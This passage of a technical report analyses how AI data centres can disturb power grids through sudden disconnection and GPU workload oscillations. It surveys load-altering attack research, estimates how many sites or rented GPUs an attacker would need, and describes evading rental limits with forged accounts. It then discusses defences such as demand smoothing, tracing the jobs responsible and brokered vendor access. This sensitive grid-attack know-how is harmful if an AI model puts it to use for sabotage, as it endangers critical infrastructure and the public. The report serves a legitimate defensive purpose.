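The formula for the rate of change of frequency gives how fast a rise begins. If 3,800 MW of demand disappeared at once from the Eastern Interconnection, with machines rated at 621 GW and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, frequency would start to climb by about 0.046 Hz per second. At that rate, it would go from 60 to 60.5 Hz in 11 seconds. In July 2026, frequency stopped rising at 60.092 Hz because generators automatically cut their output as it increased.

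Engineers call the strength of this reaction frequency response, and they often express it as the number of megawatts that moves frequency by 0.1 Hz. Past events allow a rough estimate:

response per 0.1 Hz = demand lost × 0.1 ÷ (peak frequency − 60)

The last column of the table shows the results of this formula for three accidents, assuming the frequency was exactly 60 Hz before each one. These are derived figures, not official ones.

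| Grid and date | Demand lost | Peak frequency | Derived response per 0.1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Interconnection, 10 July 2024 | 1,500 MW | 60.047 Hz | 3,200 MW |
| Eastern Interconnection, 22 July 2026 | 3,800 MW | 60.092 Hz | 4,100 MW |
| Texas, 7 December 2022 | 1,600 MW | 60.235 Hz | 700 MW |

The 2026 estimate may be too high. PJM places the frequency peak in the minute after 7:56. If Dominion's times are right, only the first 2,970 MW had left the grid by then, and the calculated response falls to 3,200 MW, the same as in 2024.

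Generators' own protection sets the upper limit for frequency. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) describes rules under which a generator's frequency relays on the Eastern Interconnection must, with some exceptions, let it run continuously below 60.5 Hz. Above that level, the relays may disconnect the generator after a delay, so a surplus of power could become a shortage. At 3,200 to 4,100 MW per 0.1 Hz, reaching 60.5 Hz would take a sudden loss of about 16,000 to 21,000 MW of load, or four to five times the loss of July 2026.

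This estimate extrapolates a long way from small disturbances, and the true figure could be much lower under worse grid conditions. A generator can reduce its output only to a certain minimum, so the response would weaken as more generators reached theirs. NERC warns that the danger is greatest when inertia is low and few generators can reduce their output further. The July 2026 event happened in the morning, when demand in PJM was almost 100,000 MW and a lot of generation must have been running. A mild spring night would probably leave less margin.

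Texas has much less margin because its grid is smaller and largely separate from its neighbours. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) describes the 2022 event, which began with several related faults near Odessa at 3:50 a.m. Oil and gas sites accounted for the largest share of the lost demand and ten large electronic loads for only about 160 MW, so this was not mainly a data centre event. But the total loss was close to Virginia's in 2024, and it moved the grid's frequency five times as far. The frequency took 12 and a half minutes to return to normal.

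ERCOT has set its frequency limit at 60.4 Hz because some Texan generators cannot withstand 60.6 Hz, the figure in the general rules for grids outside the east. Scaling up from the 2022 event suggests that losing about 2,700 MW of demand would push the frequency to 60.4 Hz. ERCOT's own analysis produced similar figures. It took account of inertia and how far generators could reduce their output, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025). ERCOT's *Status Update Effectiveness of Transmission Upgrades Load Loss* (2025) used a threshold of 2,600 MW, and by June 2026 ERCOT (2026) gave 3,200 MW as the most demand the grid could lose before it risked unstable frequency.

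PJM therefore absorbed a bigger loss in July 2026 than ERCOT considers safe. *Interim LL VRT Assessment Update* (Cheng and Huang, 2026) identifies four groups of large loads in Texas that might each disconnect more than 3,200 MW. None was operating above that level in June 2026, but the risk will grow as new sites open.

### Why voltage may become dangerous first

A loss of load that is small for a whole interconnection can be very large for the area where the voltage changes. The loss in July 2026 was less than 1 per cent of peak demand on the Eastern Interconnection, but 22 per cent of the demand in Dominion's zone at the time.

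Heavily loaded power lines absorb reactive power, and utilities install capacitor banks to make up for it. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the lines absorb much less reactive power while the capacitors keep supplying it, so the voltage rises. In July 2026, a generator close to the data centres absorbed 266 megavolt-amperes of reactive power and one farther away absorbed 150. Automatic protection and operators also disconnected capacitor banks and switched on reactors, which absorb reactive power. The last of these steps came almost four minutes after the first fault.

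The 2024 event allows a rough comparison of the voltage and frequency margins. If voltage can safely rise 10 per cent above normal, the upper line on Dominion's chart of the 2026 event, then the 7 per cent rise in 2024 used 70 per cent of that margin. Frequency used only about 9 per cent of the distance from 60 to 60.5 Hz. The real voltage limit depends on the location and on how long the rise lasts, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Virginia would have trouble with voltage well before it had trouble with frequency.

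Voltage can also spread the disturbance. In July 2026, high voltage made more data centres disconnect, which would have raised the voltage further. The disconnections stopped after one extra wave, but a larger first loss or a slower response might have allowed another. NERC notes that large loads have not shown the same sensitivity to changes in frequency, so a chain of disconnections is more likely to be caused by voltage.

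The third problem is keeping nearby generators in step with the rest of the grid. During a short circuit, generators can't deliver their full power, so they speed up slightly. Once relays clear the short circuit, demand on the grid helps slow them down again. Shamseldein and colleagues explain that if a large load disconnects during the short circuit and doesn't reconnect promptly, generators lose some of this braking effect. They might then drift so far out of step that protection systems have to disconnect them.

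NERC is particularly concerned about generators that share a site with a data centre and have only weak links to the grid. When the data centre stops drawing power, the lines may be unable to carry the surplus away. An AI campus with its own gas turbines could have this problem, especially if its owner sized the grid connection assuming the computers would use most of the turbines' output.

### When the demand comes back

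Data centres can cause a second disturbance when they reconnect. After a large loss of demand, the grid operator reduces generation and may have to shut down some units. NERC warns that too little generation may then be available when the data centres return. In the worst case, frequency would fall far enough for automatic schemes to cut off other customers.

The effect on the grid depends heavily on how quickly the demand returns. If 3,800 MW came back evenly over 30 minutes, demand would grow by about 127 MW a minute, which PJM could plan for. If it all came back within a few seconds, the effect would resemble the sudden loss of nearly four typical nuclear reactors. NERC found no significant problem with reconnection in 2024, when most of the demand stayed off the grid for hours and staff had to restore it by hand.

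A site that returns to the grid within a second of a brief dip can help balance supply and demand, because generators have hardly changed their output. A sudden return several minutes later is more dangerous, because by then operators have adjusted to the site's absence. Shamseldein and colleagues therefore recommend that data centres restore their demand in stages that the grid operator can predict.

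NERC's guideline includes a simulation in which several generators fall out of step with the grid after a data centre's demand disconnects and then recovers rapidly. This has not happened in any of the Virginia events, and the result would depend on the strength of the local network. Still, the simulation means that an intruder who could reconnect a site as well as disconnect it would have two ways to disturb the grid.

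### From accident to attack

No one is publicly known to have deliberately shut down data centres to disturb a grid, but American security agencies take the possibility seriously. At a Virginia working group in July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security warned about actors who might manipulate data centre demand, and the FBI said that adversaries could use compromised data centres or cryptocurrency mines to cause outages. The FBI also cited the Northern Virginia events as an example of how sudden changes in demand affect the grid. The Virginia State Corporation Commission reports that both agencies accepted that many threats come from mistakes or accidents.

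Shamseldein and colleagues describe four ways an attack on large loads could threaten grid reliability. An attacker could disconnect many sites at once, manipulate the power their computers draw, disable their cooling or backup systems, or cut the communications between a site and its utility.

They consider coordinated disconnection the most serious risk because thousands of megawatts of demand could disappear at once, which they say could cause high frequency, high voltage and even the separation of the grid into parts. The July 2026 accident partly tested this scenario. The grid lost thousands of megawatts of demand within two minutes and stayed together. The same loss in Texas would have exceeded ERCOT's threshold. An attacker could also choose a time when the grid was already under stress, whereas the timing of the accidents depended on a failed component or a falling tree.

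Manipulating the computers' power demand would have a much smaller effect on average frequency. By the estimates above, a 100 MW swing at one site would change the Eastern Interconnection's frequency by only about 0.003 Hz. The concern is that regular swings in demand can cause forced oscillations, which are repeated swings in grid power or voltage driven by an outside source.

An attack on support systems would eventually have the same effect on the grid as opening a breaker, but it might be slower and less even, because sites that lost cooling would shut down at different times. If 3,800 MW of demand disappeared over 15 minutes, generators would have to reduce output by about 250 MW a minute, which would be much easier to manage than the sudden loss PJM handled in July 2026. Cutting the output of many UPS units would act faster, because the servers would lose power at once.

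Shamseldein and colleagues point out that, on the grid, such an attack would look like any other loss of demand. Operators might therefore assume it was an accident, especially in a region that has had three. They could still balance the grid, but they might let the affected sites reconnect while an intruder still had control.

Losing communications with a site would not change its demand, just as the Polish wind and solar farms kept generating after operators could no longer monitor them. It would cause harm if something else went wrong at the same time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) says that risks to reliability are worse where operators lack assured visibility and control of large loads. In the Virginia events, PJM had no warning from the data centres but could still see the changes in frequency, voltage and total demand. It would need communications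 more afterwards, to find out when each site's operator planned to reconnect to the grid.

### How many sites an attacker would need

The number of sites depends mostly on their size. The table assumes that every site is drawing its full stated power and disconnects completely.

| Loss of demand | Sites of 25 MW (the 2024 average) | Campuses of 500 MW | Campuses of 1,500 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 MW (Virginia, 2024) | 60 | 3 | 1 |
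| 3,200 MW (ERCOT's threshold) | 128 | 7 | 3 |
| 3,800 MW (Virginia, 2026) | 152 | 8 | 3 |
| 16,000 MW (lower estimate for 60.5 Hz in the east) | 640 | 32 | 11 |

When most sites were small, an attacker would have needed to control dozens of them to match the 2024 accident, but one of the largest campuses now being planned could match it alone. The growth of AI makes the scenario more plausible mainly by reducing the number of separate sites an intruder has to understand.

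Even so, an attack confined to Northern Virginia would fall far short of the 16,000 MW in the last row. Dominion puts maximum demand at about 4,250 MW for the Loudoun County cluster and about 2,190 MW for the Prince William cluster. Their combined maximum is about 6,440 MW, well under half of 16,000 MW, though the two may not peak together and some data centres lie outside them. The more realistic danger there is to local voltage, for which no one has published a comparable threshold.

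An attacker might need to breach far fewer companies than there are sites. One cloud or colocation company may run many buildings in the same county, and an intruder with access to its central management system might reach several of them. The published accounts of the Virginia events do not identify the owners of the affected sites, so it is unclear how many companies accounted for the 3,800 MW.

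A shared supplier could in principle reduce the number to one, but only if its connection could send commands to equipment that can cut power to a large part of each site. The customers' networks would also have to accept the same stolen login, or the attacker would need a separate way into each. The Polish farms, which had identical gateways and probably reused passwords, came close to meeting these conditions. No comparable evidence exists for large data centres.

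Shared designs and settings matter more in an accident than in an attack, because a single fault causes the same voltage dip at every site nearby, while an attacker would still have to get into each network. Savalia says that many sites disconnected for the same reason because the industry had copied reference designs from campus to campus.

Better ride-through would make the accidents smaller and limit an attack by making other data centres less likely to follow the first ones off the grid. It would not protect a site whose controls an intruder had already reached, because ride-through settings determine how equipment responds to grid disturbances, not to commands. An intruder with enough access could also change the settings, so operators who improve them will need to restrict who can alter them remotely.

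## Power swings driven by computing workloads

A data centre can also disturb the grid without disconnecting from it, if its demand rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Large AI training jobs create this pattern in normal use and can cause forced oscillations. Large loads in Texas and Virginia have already caused accidental oscillations. Three research papers from 2026 examine whether an attacker could use computing work to destabilise a power system. Only one includes a test on a real grid, and that test was authorised and had a tiny effect.

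### Why training makes demand rise and fall

In each step of AI training, every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, works on its own share of the data. All the GPUs then exchange results before any can start the next step. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates, but its draw can fall close to the idle level while it waits for the exchange. Saving a checkpoint causes a similar dip. Tens of thousands of GPUs do this at the same time, so their dips add up instead of averaging out.

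A full cycle takes from about a second to tens of seconds, depending on the job. In a power record from a large training run, Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation between 0.2 and 3 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) shows a typical profile in which demand alternates between 50 and 100 per cent of its rated level once a second, and cites reports of swings from 10 to 100 per cent. Faster ripples of 5 to 30 Hz can occur within the high-power phase. Answering users' queries causes smaller swings because fewer servers work in step.

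*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 GPU draws up to 700 W and idles at about 100 W. Including power supply losses, each GPU's demand on the grid changes by about 667 W, so 100,000 of them produce a swing of 66.7 MW.

A square-shaped swing like this is the sum of several smooth waves. One has the same rate as the training cycle, and the others run at two, three or more times that rate. Krajacic and colleagues' formula for their size can be written as:

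amplitude of wave h = (2 × swing ÷ (h × π)) × |sin(h × π × D)|

Here h is 1 for the main wave, 2 for the wave at twice its rate, and so on, and D is the share of each cycle spent at high power. If D is 0.8, the 66.7 MW swing contains a main wave that rises and falls 25 MW around the average and a second wave that rises and falls 20 MW. A job that repeats every two seconds would therefore vary the load on the grid at 0.5 Hz and almost as strongly at 1 Hz.

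### How resonance amplifies a small swing

If one generator gets slightly ahead of the others, electrical forces pull it back, it overshoots, and it rocks back and forth at its natural frequency until the motion dies away. Engineers call each such pattern a mode, and they call whatever makes it die away damping. Resonance occurs when an outside push repeats at about the frequency of a mode. This can make the oscillation larger, just as well-timed pushes send a child on a playground swing higher.

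For a simple mode with light damping, the amplification at resonance is roughly:

amplification = 1 ÷ (2 × damping ratio)

With a damping ratio of 5 per cent, the response is ten times what the same push would cause if applied very slowly, and at 0.5 per cent it is a hundred times. The swings have to continue long enough for the oscillation to build up. A 0.5 Hz mode with 5 per cent damping takes about six seconds to reach 63 per cent of its full size.

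This is why a modest power swing can matter even though a 100 MW swing in Northern Virginia is estimated to barely move the average frequency of the Eastern Interconnection. Groups of generators can swing against each other while the average stays almost constant. Shamseldein and colleagues divide the risks into three bands.

| Rate of the swings | What can resonate | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
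| Below about 1 Hz | Groups of generators at opposite ends of long transmission lines | Power surges back and forth between regions |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or close together | Stress on generator controls, and disconnection in severe cases |
| About 5 Hz and above | Sections of a turbine and generator shaft that twist against each other | Metal fatigue or a broken shaft |

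The basic frequency of the power swings from training falls mainly in the first two bands. Faster fluctuations can reach the third, which Choukse and colleagues start at about 7 Hz.

Generator shafts may tolerate only small power swings. In *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, a presentation by ERCOT engineers, Zhang and Rose (2026) give the example of a shaft that can bear a continuous variation in torque equal to 10 per cent of its rating. If resonance multiplies the disturbance tenfold, the generator can withstand a variation of only 1 per cent in its electrical output, or 1 MW for a 100 MW machine. Shamseldein and colleagues similarly see a credible risk of early failure when sustained swings at a generator exceed 1 to 2 per cent of its rated power. Wear accumulates with repeated swings, and one every three seconds produces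 28,800 stress cycles a day.

The effect of a power swing depends as much on where the data centre connects to the grid as on the swing's size. In Krajacic and colleagues' equations, the same swing can strongly excite an oscillation mode from one connection point and hardly affect it from another. When two data centres swing in step, their effects can reinforce each other or partly cancel out, depending on how the grid between them delays and weakens each swing. In the researchers' simulations, large enough swings could make an oscillation grow without limit in a previously stable system.

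Grid engineers have met this problem before with arc furnaces, smelters and particle accelerators. Generators can cause it too. Choukse and colleagues describe a faulty power plant in Florida that set off an oscillation in January 2019 with a power swing of about 200 MW. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but it stopped only when the faulty unit went out of service. They warn that the synchronised part of a large training job could be much bigger than 200 MW.

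### The oscillations in Texas and Virginia

The Texan event took place on ERCOT's grid between July and October 2024. Shamseldein and colleagues report power swings of about 37 MW at 23 Hz. The swings shrank markedly after one large site reduced its demand, which confirmed that the site was the source. In the ERCOT presentation *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, Yazdanpanah (2025) gives about 40 MW for 24 July and about 50 MW from peak to trough for 25 October. The figures may describe different moments in the same series of swings.

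In Dominion's area, a 14.7 Hz voltage oscillation grew over time in a district with many data centres. It worsened after local hydroelectric plants reduced their output, which weakened the local grid. Shamseldein and colleagues do not give the oscillation's size in megawatts. Zhang and Rose list another Dominion event, at 1 to 11 Hz.

Both 14.7 and 23 Hz are well above the frequency of training's basic cycle. According to ESIG, oscillations driven by large loads can come from AI training or from the electronics in backup power equipment, so the two events are weak evidence about training. They do show that one customer's equipment can make the surrounding grid oscillate. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, cite monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz, which fits training much better.

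Krajacic and colleagues argue that operators cannot simply disconnect a data centre as they would a faulty device. In Texas, however, cutting the site's demand worked. This would be harder with a 500 MW campus, because disconnecting it abruptly would replace the oscillation with a sudden loss of load.

### From hijacked appliances to rented processors

A load-altering attack disturbs the grid by changing electricity demand. The idea predates AI data centres. In 2018 Soltan and colleagues simulated an attacker who hijacks large numbers of internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and heaters, and switches them on or off together. They concluded that this could disturb the grid's frequency, overload lines and, in the worst cases, start a cascade of failures. Huang and colleagues replied in 2019 that the earlier work had not fully represented the grid's protections. When they included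 measures such as automatic load shedding, most attacks caused limited outages rather than a general blackout.

Neither study was about data centres, but the disagreement matters for the newer work because a simulation that leaves out protection will tend to exaggerate the damage. In *Rented Oscillations*, Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that an attacker who uses appliances must first break into a vast number of them, whereas cloud companies rent powerful computers to anyone who can pay.

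### Bit2Watt: fast swings on a small test grid

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a tenant who uses ordinary access to rented GPUs to make the GPUs' power demand fluctuate thousands of times a second. The attack targets the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries near the data centre. These inverters rely on fast electronic controls, which can resonate at high frequencies.

The researchers tested six GPU models in their laboratory, using both a purpose-built program and a modified training job. Power swung by about 100 to 355 W per GPU, at rates of up to 6,000 Hz. When they changed the supply voltage of a cluster of roughly 100 GPUs by more than 10 per cent, its power demand changed by only about 1 per cent. Such nearly constant demand can make a voltage disturbance worse.

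Their largest attack experiment used six GPUs in three workstations, on a test grid with a total demand of about 8 kW. Simulated solar panels and a real inverter supplied roughly 40 per cent of the power. The attack distorted the current that the UPS drew from the supply. It also raised the ripple on the UPS's internal DC voltage from 0.45 to 2.82 per cent, above the recommended limit, but did not black out the test grid.

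The more dramatic results come from simulations. In a 1 MW local system that gets 90 per cent of its power through inverters, 1,000 manipulated GPUs raised the distortion of the current to 46.8 per cent, against a guideline of 13 per cent. The damping ratio fell to −0.27, so oscillations would grow instead of dying away. The simulated GPUs all switched at the same instant, but Ji and colleagues calculate that timing errors of a ten-thousandth of a second would cut the combined swing by about a fifth at 2,000 Hz.

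They then simulated a cascade on a model of the European transmission network. A disturbance affecting 2 per cent of demand led to the loss of 1,238 lines and about 81 per cent of the load. On a 300 GW grid, 2 per cent is 6 GW, equal to the demand of twelve 500 MW campuses. The paper's experiment used only six GPUs, and the paper contains no experiment at a scale in between that shows a local disturbance spreading to high-voltage lines.

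Alexakis and colleagues object that a data centre's power electronics absorb most of such a fast signal before it reaches the wider grid. A rough calculation from their model implies that almost all of a 1 Hz swing would pass through the server power supplies and the UPS, but less than 0.1 per cent of a 1,000 Hz swing would. Slow swings get through because the equipment has to keep drawing the power the servers use, and its capacitors store too little energy to cover a gap of half a second.

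Ji and colleagues' measurements partly support the objection. The server power supplies filtered out much of the fast variation, and the UPS removed more. But the rapid changes also pushed the UPS to its current limit, which turned some of the disturbance into slower distortion at roughly 200 to 700 Hz. The simple filter in Alexakis and colleagues' model would not capture this effect. Bit2Watt is therefore a plausible threat to power quality inside a site or on a small local network, but those frequencies are far above those at which generators in different regions swing against each other.

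### Rented Oscillations: slower swings that reach the grid

Alexakis and colleagues describe an attacker who uses slower power swings, which pass through the power electronics. The attacker rents many machines in one region and runs deliberately inefficient training jobs on them in sync. Because rental companies limit how much one customer can use, the attacker opens many accounts with forged identities or stolen payment cards. Each job would look like an ordinary, badly written training job.

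In a test on one GPU, power closely followed the intended pattern below about 2 Hz but no longer followed it above about 5 Hz. The researchers then got permission to experiment on one of the world's 20 most powerful supercomputers. Its GPUs were not yet available, so they used several nodes with ordinary processors and varied their load once a second. The voltage in a laboratory about a kilometre away, supplied by the same substation, began to oscillate at the same rate, by 0.2 V from peak to trough.

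On a 230 V supply, that is less than 0.1 per cent. Alexakis and colleagues attribute the small effect to their using only a small share of the machine and to the batteries and flywheels that support it. The experiment shows that coordinated computing can produce a measurable swing outside the building. It gives little indication of how a larger attack would affect generators, and without a figure for the power the nodes drew, no one can scale the result up.

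The evidence for serious harm is again simulated. On a standard test network with 16 generators, a data centre averaging 420 MW drove some generators' automatic controls to their limits, where they could no longer properly help to damp oscillations. The strongest response was about nine times what a simpler calculation predicted, a difference of 19 decibels. The researchers had reduced one generator's inertia by 30 per cent to make the effect clearer. Even then the oscillation stayed within bounds, though they warn that a sustained one could lead generators to disconnect.

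For a more realistic case, the researchers modelled the Saudi transmission network from public information, with 799 connection points and 73 generators. They took the pattern of demand from twenty real servers, with a combined peak of about 9 kW, and scaled it up more than 100,000 times to represent a 1 GW data centre entirely under the attacker's control. Demand alternated between about 0.82 and 1.1 GW, with brief spikes beyond that range. The frequency at one generator varied by 0.067 Hz (a root-mean-square average). The disturbance was persistent but did not cause a blackout in the simulation.

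Customers could also cause smaller power swings by accident. In the facility model, when one training job filled the site, demand swung by 58 per cent of its average. When many small jobs ran at widely spread rates, the swing was 12 per cent. Three large jobs running at similar rates alongside many small ones produced a swing of 29 per cent without any coordination, so operators cannot assume that a site with many tenants has steady demand.

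### Microgrids: two attacks at once

A microgrid is a small local power system, often with its own solar panels and batteries. In *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026) simulate one that supplies an AI data centre. The attacker sends unusually computing-intensive requests to the AI service and also makes small changes to the solar inverter's control settings.

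The system became unstable only when the inverter changes and the manipulated demand were combined. A stability calculation gives each case a growth rate, negative if disturbances die away and positive if they grow. At the moment the researchers examined in detail, the worst growth rate was −0.341 per second for the inverter changes alone and −1.317 for the manipulated demand alone. With both together, the worst rate was +0.734, which would double a disturbance in just under a second.

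The combined attack's success also depended on timing. Over five simulated days, it could destabilise the microgrid under at least one plausible set of conditions about 66 per cent of the time, but across at least 90 per cent of the weighted range of conditions for only 41 of the 7,200 minutes. During one of those periods, the inverter's frequency swung between 37.8 and 61.35 Hz on a 50 Hz system. A real inverter would probably disconnect long before reaching such extremes, so in practice the attack might cause a loss of solar power rather than a prolonged oscillation.

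The simulated attacks involved data centre loads of about 20 to 25 kW, less than a fifth of the 130 kW rack in the earlier cooling example. Yu and colleagues built their model from electrical measurements taken at a university data centre but did not test the attack on hardware.

| Study | Largest attack test on hardware | Largest simulated case |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Six GPUs on an 8 kW test grid | A cascade across a model of the European network |
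| Alexakis and colleagues | Part of a supercomputer, moving a nearby supply by 0.2 V | Data centres of 1 GW or more on a model of the Saudi network |
| Yu and colleagues | None | A microgrid with a load of about 20 to 25 kW |

### What a tenant needs and what a vendor's login gives

A malicious tenant could cause a power swing without breaking into anything, but a 100 MW swing would take about 150,000 GPUs at 667 W per GPU. Ji and colleagues quote rental prices of up to $2.99 an hour for a high-performance GPU, so renting that many would cost up to about $450,000 an hour. A state could afford that, but it would struggle to rent so many GPUs in one region unnoticed.

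The attacking tenant also has to keep the jobs synchronised long enough to build up an oscillation at a frequency the local grid is sensitive to. That sensitivity changes as generators start and stop. Batteries or power smoothing at the site could remove much of the swing, and the tenant might not know whether the site has them.

An intruder using a supplier's connection would have to break in and learn how the plant works, but could then open a breaker or switch off UPS output with a few commands. The effect would not depend on resonance or weeks of renting computing capacity, and it could remove the site's whole demand instead of the part one tenant controls.

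In Yu and colleagues' attack, manipulating power demand takes only a user account, but changing the inverter's settings requires access to its control interface, which a supplier's remote connection could provide. The attacker also needs readings from the microgrid's sensors. Even an ordinary training job might disturb the grid if an intruder could turn off the site's smoothing equipment.

Some of the largest AI campuses have no outside tenants and run one company's training jobs. An outsider who wanted to cause power swings there would have to compromise the job-scheduling software or recruit someone who runs it. Either attack would go through ordinary computing systems, so separating the control network from the office network would not stop it.

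### Smoothing demand and what it costs

The most direct defence is to stop the swings from reaching the grid, which would protect against accidents as well as attacks. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

The first method is software that gives GPUs extra calculations whenever their power is about to drop. One version, called Firefly, slowed the main job by less than 5 per cent, but it also used many CPU cores, and a fault in the extra calculations could crash the training. These calculations waste energy unless their results are useful. The method also usually needs the customer's cooperation, so it would offer little protection against a malicious customer.

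The second method uses a feature of Nvidia's GB200 chips that limits how fast their power can change and sets a minimum power level. In a simulation based on a real training record, a minimum of 90 per cent of the rated maximum increased energy use by 10.5 per cent, which would be about 92 GWh a year for a job that averages 100 MW. Power can still vary by about 20 per cent, because the minimum cannot go above 90 per cent and a GPU can briefly exceed its rated power by 10 per cent. A 100 MW job therefore could not meet a 10 MW limit on power swings. Using the feature also wears the chip, which has a built-in counter to track this.

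Cloud companies can set these limits from outside the customer's software, which makes the feature more useful against a hostile tenant. They would have to prevent the tenant from changing the settings back.

The third method puts energy storage in each rack, to charge during the dips and discharge during the peaks. It wastes little energy and does not slow the training, but it costs more and takes up space. The storage needed to flatten one cycle is:

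energy = swing × D × (1 − D) × length of cycle

For the 66.7 MW swing, with D at 0.8 and a ten-second cycle, this comes to 107 megajoules, or about 30 kWh. Spread across 100,000 GPUs, that is very little each. The hard part is charging and discharging the storage more than 8,000 times a day.

Smoothing the start or stop of a job involves far more energy than smoothing the regular cycle. If 100 MW of computing stops at once and grid demand must fall evenly over ten minutes, something has to absorb about 8.3 MWh, nearly 300 times as much as in the regular cycle. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend rack storage for the regular cycle and the GPUs' own controls for starting and stopping. For even larger training sites, they suggest adding big batteries.

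They also propose a last line of defence that watches for dangerous frequencies and first slows the computing when it detects them. If that failed, it could disconnect circuits. Operators would need to keep any disconnection small or gradual, for the same reason that abruptly disconnecting a whole campus is risky.

### Finding the jobs responsible

Smoothing may be too expensive for an operator whose demand is normally steady. Such an operator could instead measure each job's power and work out which ones are causing a swing. Alexakis and colleagues calculate a job's contribution as:

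contribution = ∫p² dt + 2 × ∫(p × q) dt

Here p is how far the job's power is from its average at each moment, and q is the same measure for all the other jobs combined. The second term is positive if the job reinforces the rest and negative if it offsets them. In a simulated facility with 5,040 nodes, three jobs caused the oscillation, and the method ranked all 3,455 of their nodes above every other node. The method cannot show whether a customer meant to cause harm, so the operator would still have to decide whether to contact, restrict or disconnect the customer.

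Measurements have to be fast enough to capture these power swings. Ji and colleagues found that routine monitoring averages out much of their attack's signal, and that dedicated sensors on the power lines detected it far better. Grid operators have a similar problem. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) explains that the standard for the grid's usual high-speed sensors guarantees accuracy only for oscillations up to 2 or 5 Hz, depending on the sensor type. Faster oscillations, such as the 14.7 and 23 Hz events, can look smaller than they are. Recording the full waveform solves this but creates far more data to send and store.

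Once an operator knows which jobs are synchronised, it can delay some of them so that one job's power peak coincides with another's dip. Alexakis and colleagues call this interleaving. In a simulation of 100 synchronised jobs, interleaving cut the average oscillation from 30.7 to 4.6 MW, and in the Saudi test with real servers it cut the scaled-up oscillation from 199 to 31 MW.

Interleaving loses some computing time, because jobs must share a common rhythm and the faster ones have to wait. When the researchers coordinated two simulated data centres in different cities, one job slowed by 6 per cent and the pair kept 96.8 per cent of their combined output. Interleaving was less effective when the jobs' rhythm was irregular. It also requires the operator to control the timing of customers' work, which many rental contracts may not allow. A single job that fills a whole site has no other job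 nearby to offset its power swings.

Checking customers' identities could stop an attacker from getting enough machines. One person could evade per-customer limits by opening many accounts, so a rental company would need to look for payment details, owners or behaviour shared across accounts. Alexakis and colleagues also suggest making customers declare training jobs in advance. The operator could then compare each machine's power use with the declaration. Such checks would slow honest customers and raise privacy concerns. They would probably catch a fraudster with stolen cards more easily than a state using a real company as a front, and they would not help if an attacker took over an established customer's account.

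## Designs for safer vendor access

Even at a site that smooths its power demand, an intruder could use a supplier's connection to open a breaker or switch off a pump. Operators can't ban these connections, because suppliers keep much of the plant running. The main official advice on making them safer is *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in January 2026 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States. Its eight principles are goals rather than minimum requirements. North American rules already make some similar controls mandatory for parts of the grid.

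### From permanent links to brokered sessions

NCSC's advice starts with a written business case for each connection, which should explain why the site needs the connection, what an intruder could do with it, what new dependencies it creates and which senior person owns the risk. At a data centre, the operator would have to justify giving the chiller manufacturer its own gateway when the controls contractor already has access. NCSC also wants customers to know every component in a product, because an undocumented device could change how the product connects.

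The next principle is to limit exposure. Operators should switch a link on only when someone needs it, which NCSC calls just-in-time access. If an engineer needs two hours a month, the link is open for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.3 per cent of the time.

A vendor's engineer should never connect directly to the equipment. NCSC recommends a broker, an intermediate server in a buffer zone that accepts the engineer's connection and relays it. The control network opens its own connection outwards to the broker, so its firewall doesn't have to accept incoming ones. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that unmanaged outbound connections are also a significant risk. The firewall should therefore let the control network contact the broker but not the internet in general.

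All suppliers should share one well-protected route instead of each having a separate VPN. A shared route is easier to monitor, but it is also a more valuable target. In Poland, attackers with administrator rights on one gateway could cross every network segment behind it. A data centre could reduce this risk by putting a second firewall, with different administrators and passwords, behind the broker that controls the shared route. NCSC says that equipment on the boundary must be up to date and easy to replace, and that operators should never rely on an obsolete device as a security control.

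Operators should keep old protocols such as Modbus inside isolated parts of the control network, move to secure versions where they can, and choose equipment whose cryptographic algorithms they can replace later. The ability to replace algorithms looked more valuable after OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026 that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

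NCSC also advises operators to limit the damage from an intruder who gets in. On an undivided network, a contractor who connects to one machine may be able to reach all the others. IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, addresses this by grouping equipment with similar security needs into zones and linking the zones through controlled paths called conduits. NIST adds that firewalls should allow traffic only between neighbouring levels of the network, and that safety systems may need physically separate switches.

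Cisco (2026), which sells network equipment, suggests dividing a data centre's cooling into zones by plant, group of machines, water loop or server hall. Each manufacturer could then reach only the machines it services. No zone should contain more machines than the hall can spare. If a hall has five chillers and needs four, an intruder confined to one chiller's zone can't shut down the hall's cooling. The spare is much less useful if all five chillers share a zone.

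The last two principles cover monitoring and isolation. Staff sometimes switch off alarms during maintenance to avoid false alerts, and the NCSC warns that attackers could use a maintenance job as cover. Operators also need a tested plan for cutting connections. If a UPS supplier is breached, a well-designed system lets the operator suspend that supplier's access and keep the others connected. The supplier's contract should allow for engineers to come in person while its access is suspended.

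### Two hours for a chiller engineer

Suppose chiller 3 keeps shutting down, an engineer at the manufacturer needs to examine its controller from 2 to 4 p.m., and someone has stolen the engineer's password. Under the NCSC and NIST advice, the job could go as follows.

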